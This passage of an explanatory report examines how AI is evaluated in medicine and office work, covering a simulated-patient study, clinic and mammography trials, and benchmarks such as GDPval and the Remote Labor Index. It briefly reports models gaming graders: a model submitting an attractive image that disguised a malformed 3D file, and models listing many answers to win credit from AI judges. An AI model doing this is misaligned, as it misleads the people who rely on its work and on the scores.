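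The second alternative replaced the participants with a language model. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice the rate of real people, and chose the right level of care in 57.3%.

The simulation was too easy, and it was also poor at showing which scenarios cause trouble. When simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing the level of care, real people scored only 6 to 10 points higher, depending on the chatbot. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated. Ten attempts by one model playing the same patient are also much closer to one participant than to ten. Real people differed from one another, whereas in 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot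 and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Ahmed Alaa and colleagues argue that claims such as "reasons like a physician" need the kind of evidence that psychologists demand of their tests. They used real clinical data to evaluate popular medical benchmarks and found significant gaps in construct validity. A hospital could check an exam's criterion validity by comparing several models' exam scores with their accuracy on its own past records.

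### Measuring errors in a clinic

Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tool for clinicians in a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, carried out the study with OpenAI. The tool, AI Consult, read clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the final decisions. Independent doctors rated visits by clinicians with and without the tool, and found that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

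The tool avoided some of the problems that made participants in the Oxford study fail, because a trained person had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, and could judge whether a warning made sense. However, OpenAI had an interest in a good result, and the ratings measure the quality of care rather than whether patients recovered.

### Cancers that screening missed

The strongest clinical evidence comes from a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening, which included about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first rated each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

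The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others have grown quickly since. Counting them doesn't require an answer key written in advance, because the missed cancers eventually come to light. The figures per group were as follows:

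| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase. But sensitivity can make a screening method look better than it is, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever harm the woman, and finding more of them raises sensitivity without helping anyone. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the trial can't yet show how many of these were dangerous.

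Interval cancers are better evidence because finding harmless tumours doesn't reduce their number. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't prove that AI prevents them. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI is not appreciably worse than the usual method, and it did. This is useful for a health service short of radiologists, because earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the reading workload by 44%.

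Even interval cancers are a substitute for the outcome that matters most, deaths from breast cancer. Measuring deaths would take a larger trial and many more years. The Swedish trial took almost five years from the first enrolment, in April 2021, to the publication of its full results.

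## Two answers to whether AI can do office work: GDPval and tests of whole projects

Office work rarely has a later outcome that reveals mistakes, as interval cancers do in screening, and a client may never learn that another consultant would have written a better report. Tests of office work therefore depend on someone judging the finished product. In late 2025, two such tests had very different results. In OpenAI's GDPval, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against experienced professionals. In the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, it did at least as well as the professional on 1.7% of projects.

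### How OpenAI built GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation met this condition if at least 60% of its duties were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and social workers.

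Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, any files it requires, and the professional's finished work, known as the deliverable. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. At least three people reviewed each task, and one from the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the information given. The professionals who wrote the tasks estimated that they take about seven hours on average.

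OpenAI's published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Another professional from the same occupation reads the request, then ranks the unlabelled deliverables or calls a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model's deliverable wins or ties. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With three attempts at each task and three graders per attempt, testing one model required 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Graders could sometimes recognise a model's style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so the grading was not perfectly blind.

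Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, at 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

### Ties and disagreements in the headline figure

A score of 50% on GDPval is often read as parity with professionals. That is right only if ties are rare or count as half a win. Two equally good workers who tie 20% of the time would each win 40% of comparisons, so each would have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. In general, if *t* is the share of ties, parity is at (1 + *t*)/2. The table applies this to the two scores that Brand and Burnham split into wins and ties:

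| | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 60% | 50% |
| Ties | 14% | 21% |
| Wins or ties (headline figure) | 74% | 71% |
| Parity on the headline figure | 57% | 60.5% |
| Wins plus half of ties | 67% | 60.5% |

Both models are above parity, but by a smaller margin than in their headline figures. The gap between them also depends on how ties are counted. It is 3 points on the headline figure, 6.5 if ties count as half, and 10 on wins alone.

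Two professionals judging the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. If we ignore ties and assume that one deliverable in each pair is better and that each grader independently recognises it with probability *a*, then two graders are both right or both wrong with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². For this to equal 0.71, each grader must be right about 82% of the time.

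A model whose work really is better on 80% of tasks would then score 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 69%, and one whose work is better on 20% would score 31%. Grading errors pull scores towards 50%, raising those of weak models and lowering those of strong ones. Hiring more graders doesn't remove this effect if the score still averages their individual verdicts.

The calculation is only rough, because graders agreed more often about the weakest models. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, below the 18% that a model would get from grading errors alone if its deliverables were never better than the experts'. Some disagreements are also matters of taste, as with the code maintainers, rather than mistakes by either grader.

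### Half of the comparisons is not half of the job

Parity on GDPval means that graders are about as likely to prefer a model's deliverable as one professional's, on a task that someone else has defined. The test leaves out work that requires proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Suppose tasks like GDPval's take up 40% of an accountant's week, and meetings, chasing missing figures and deciding what to do take up the rest. A model at parity would match or beat the accountant on roughly half of that 40%, or a fifth of the week.

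Checking the deliverables also takes time, as it does with AI-written code. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time a professional would save by trying GPT-5 once and doing the task by hand if the result fell short. The average task took a person 404 minutes and the model about 4.5 minutes, and checking the model's work took 109 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the professional would still do 61% of tasks by hand, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. Using the model therefore makes the professional only 1.12 times faster, even though the model itself is 90 times faster than the professional. If the other times stayed the same, a win rate of 74% would raise the speedup to about 1.8 times.

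### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly from work that clients had already paid for. They hired 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from other sources and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240, including architectural plans, product animations, music arrangements and web games. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

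Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's. The AI passes a project if a majority judge that its work meets the client's brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects the AI passes.

Nearly every project failed, so the evaluators would often have agreed even by chance. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.9% of deliverables would agree just as often, because both would reject nearly everything. The team did audit every deliverable marked as a success, which protects against undeserved passes.

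Manus, the best of the first agents tested, passed 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The increase is not due to the models alone, because they worked under better conditions than the first agents. They had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work before submission. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

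### The Berkeley test and its scores below 25%

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields of computer-based work. More than 250 experts helped build it in a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, and contributors submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant software, and a program compares its output with a hidden reference.

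In most tasks, the output must meet a basic condition to earn any points. A plan for a cutting machine, for example, scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest is. The program then scores the output's quality. A task counts as a pass only if the output receives full marks.

The best agent in the study, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the 38 hardest. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reported in its headline that AI models had scored below 25% on job tasks. But the published results include no human score, so they don't show how often a second professional would get full marks under the same rules.

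The headline soon went out of date. In July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported a pass rate of 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, but that figure is for a revised set of 122 tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% on the old set of 152 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 42.6% on the revised set. Both percentages amount to 52 passes, so Astra's score rose only because the revised set has fewer tasks.

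| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals from their own work | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts' past projects |
| Human working time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| What counts as success | A grader prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | Most evaluators find it at least as good and acceptable to a client | Full marks from a program |
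| Best score at release | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026, revised tasks) |

### Length and missing context explain little of the gap

Models score lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, but its much longer tasks may not be the reason. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. In the Remote Labor Index, however, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. The Center for AI Safety concluded that METR's time horizons did not suit this mix of work, because some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, are hard for AI and some long ones are easy.

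APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, is further evidence against task length as the main cause. Its tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law take about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. The comparison is imperfect because Mercor's reviewers revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and an AI judge graded the answers against a list of criteria.

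Missing context can't explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index either, because both supply the necessary information. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who did the project provided the brief and the files, and reviewers checked that they were complete. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files that the agent has to sort through, which may contribute to the lower scores on that benchmark.

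Missing context limits what we can conclude about jobs from any of these scores. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. METR's agents also did worse on messier tasks.

### File formats, tools and the choice of tasks

The best-supported explanation is that the tests contain different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its deliverables are usually documents, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio work, partly because evaluators had to be able to inspect the results in a web viewer. The few successful AI deliverables in the first round were mainly sound editing, images, reports and charts made with code, which need little of the 3D or video work that the agents failed at in other projects.

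The failures fit this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that 17.6% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files, 35.7% were incomplete and 45.6% were of poor quality. Some agents submitted eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. In the first tests, the agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software, and these limits probably lowered some scores. But Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software and still passed only about 4% of projects.

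Tools matter in Agents' Last Exam too. Graphical programs are the main tool in 34% of its public tasks, but agents often avoided them and wrote their own scripts instead. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of specialised knowledge. They found that roughly three quarters of the failures of Claude Code running Opus 4.7 involved misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.

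The evidence can't show how much of the gap comes from file formats and how much from weak software or unfamiliar subjects, because these differences occur together. One could isolate the effect of format by giving the same agent projects that differ only in the required format.

### Full marks, preferences and usable work

All-or-nothing grading lowers the pass rate on Agents' Last Exam. Gemini 4 Carbon earned an average of 77.4% of the available marks but full marks on only 45.9% of the tasks. The full-marks rate matters more to a firm that wants to use the work without checking it, while the average may matter more to someone who can fix a few mistakes. Neither figure can be converted into a GDPval score, because a deliverable with a mistake can still be better than a professional's.

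This difference doesn't explain the low scores in the Remote Labor Index, which also counts a tie with the professional as a success. The index requires that a client would accept the work, which may make it stricter than GDPval, but neither team reports grading the same deliverables under both rules, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Comparative grading can also be stricter than an absolute standard, because usable work loses whenever the professional's is better. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The raters judged about 29% unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis. They judged another 23% better than the human's work and the remaining 48% acceptable but weaker.

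GPT-5's win rate was only 39%, but 71% of its losing deliverables were usable. If all its other deliverables were usable too, the usable share of its work was about 82% (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71). On the same figures, nearly 2% of all its deliverables would have been catastrophic. GDPval counts a catastrophic deliverable as one loss, the same as a sound report with a dull layout, but an employer who had to deal with the consequences would not treat the two as equal.

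*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows how much the standard matters. Experienced workers evaluated AI on more than 6,000 text tasks. According to Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026), AI's work was usable without edits on roughly 65% of tasks in late 2025, but the success rate never exceeded 50% when the standard was "superior" work.

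It is unclear how much the severity of failures explains the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Missing or corrupted files are serious failures, but nobody has rated the failures in both tests on the same scale.

### Whether comparisons reward presentation

Graders who compare two deliverables may prefer the one that looks better. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about what OpenAI did to make graders think like a paying customer rather than judge by superficial features. The first GDPval results give some support to this worry. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors.

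The reply is that presentation is part of the job. A client who can't read a chart has a real complaint, even if the numbers are right. The graders also worked in the relevant occupation, spent over an hour on each comparison and explained their choices in writing. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions, which is a substantive failure.

When OpenAI gave GPT-5 general instructions that were mostly about checking its formatting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, since OpenAI also told the model to check that it had done what the client asked. Many slides still had serious formatting errors, so perfect formatting might have raised the win rate further. Presentation clearly affects the score, but this experiment doesn't suggest that presentation accounts for most of the score.

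Errors that a grader doesn't notice are a more serious problem. Benjamin Liu, who worked on Agents' Last Exam, worries less about the pass rate than about answers that look plausible but are subtly wrong, according to UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026). For a bathroom redesign in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude and malformed, but an evaluator could discover this only by opening the file.

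A program that compares work with a hidden reference can catch a wrong number that a hurried grader would miss. But like the coding tests, it may reject good work that differs from the reference. Sun and colleagues had experts review the checks to make sure they were neither too narrow nor too lenient.

### What automated graders add and lose

Because expert grading is slow, OpenAI also released an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Agreement was lower for strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably, for instance when they required internet access or software in a language other than Python. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

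High agreement with people does not guarantee an accurate score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched the human one. On newer models, it was much too generous:

| Model | Pass rate from human evaluators | Pass rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

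If the judge accepted all of GPT-5.5's good deliverables, it needed to accept only about 12% of the bad ones to produce this result. It would then agree with the human evaluators on 88% of projects and still nearly triple the score. Because the judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, the Center for AI Safety considers it useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring how much work AI can do. The Center attributes the errors to the judge's difficulty using professional software, a weakness it shares with the agents it grades.

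GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, compares models with one another rather than with people. As of February 2026, it used Gemini 3 Pro to compare models' deliverables on the public tasks and turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts how often one competitor will beat another. The same software runs every model, which makes the comparison fairer, and testing a new model doesn't require a year of expert labour. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But a model can lead the ratings without matching a single professional.

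When an AI judge checks answers against a list of criteria, models can also get undeserved credit by giving many possible answers, one of which may be right. Mercor (2026) changed the APEX-Agents judge to give no credit for this and told the models not to do it. Its experts also audited the tasks to make sure each had a single correct answer. This makes automatic grading more reliable but leaves out office work with several good solutions.
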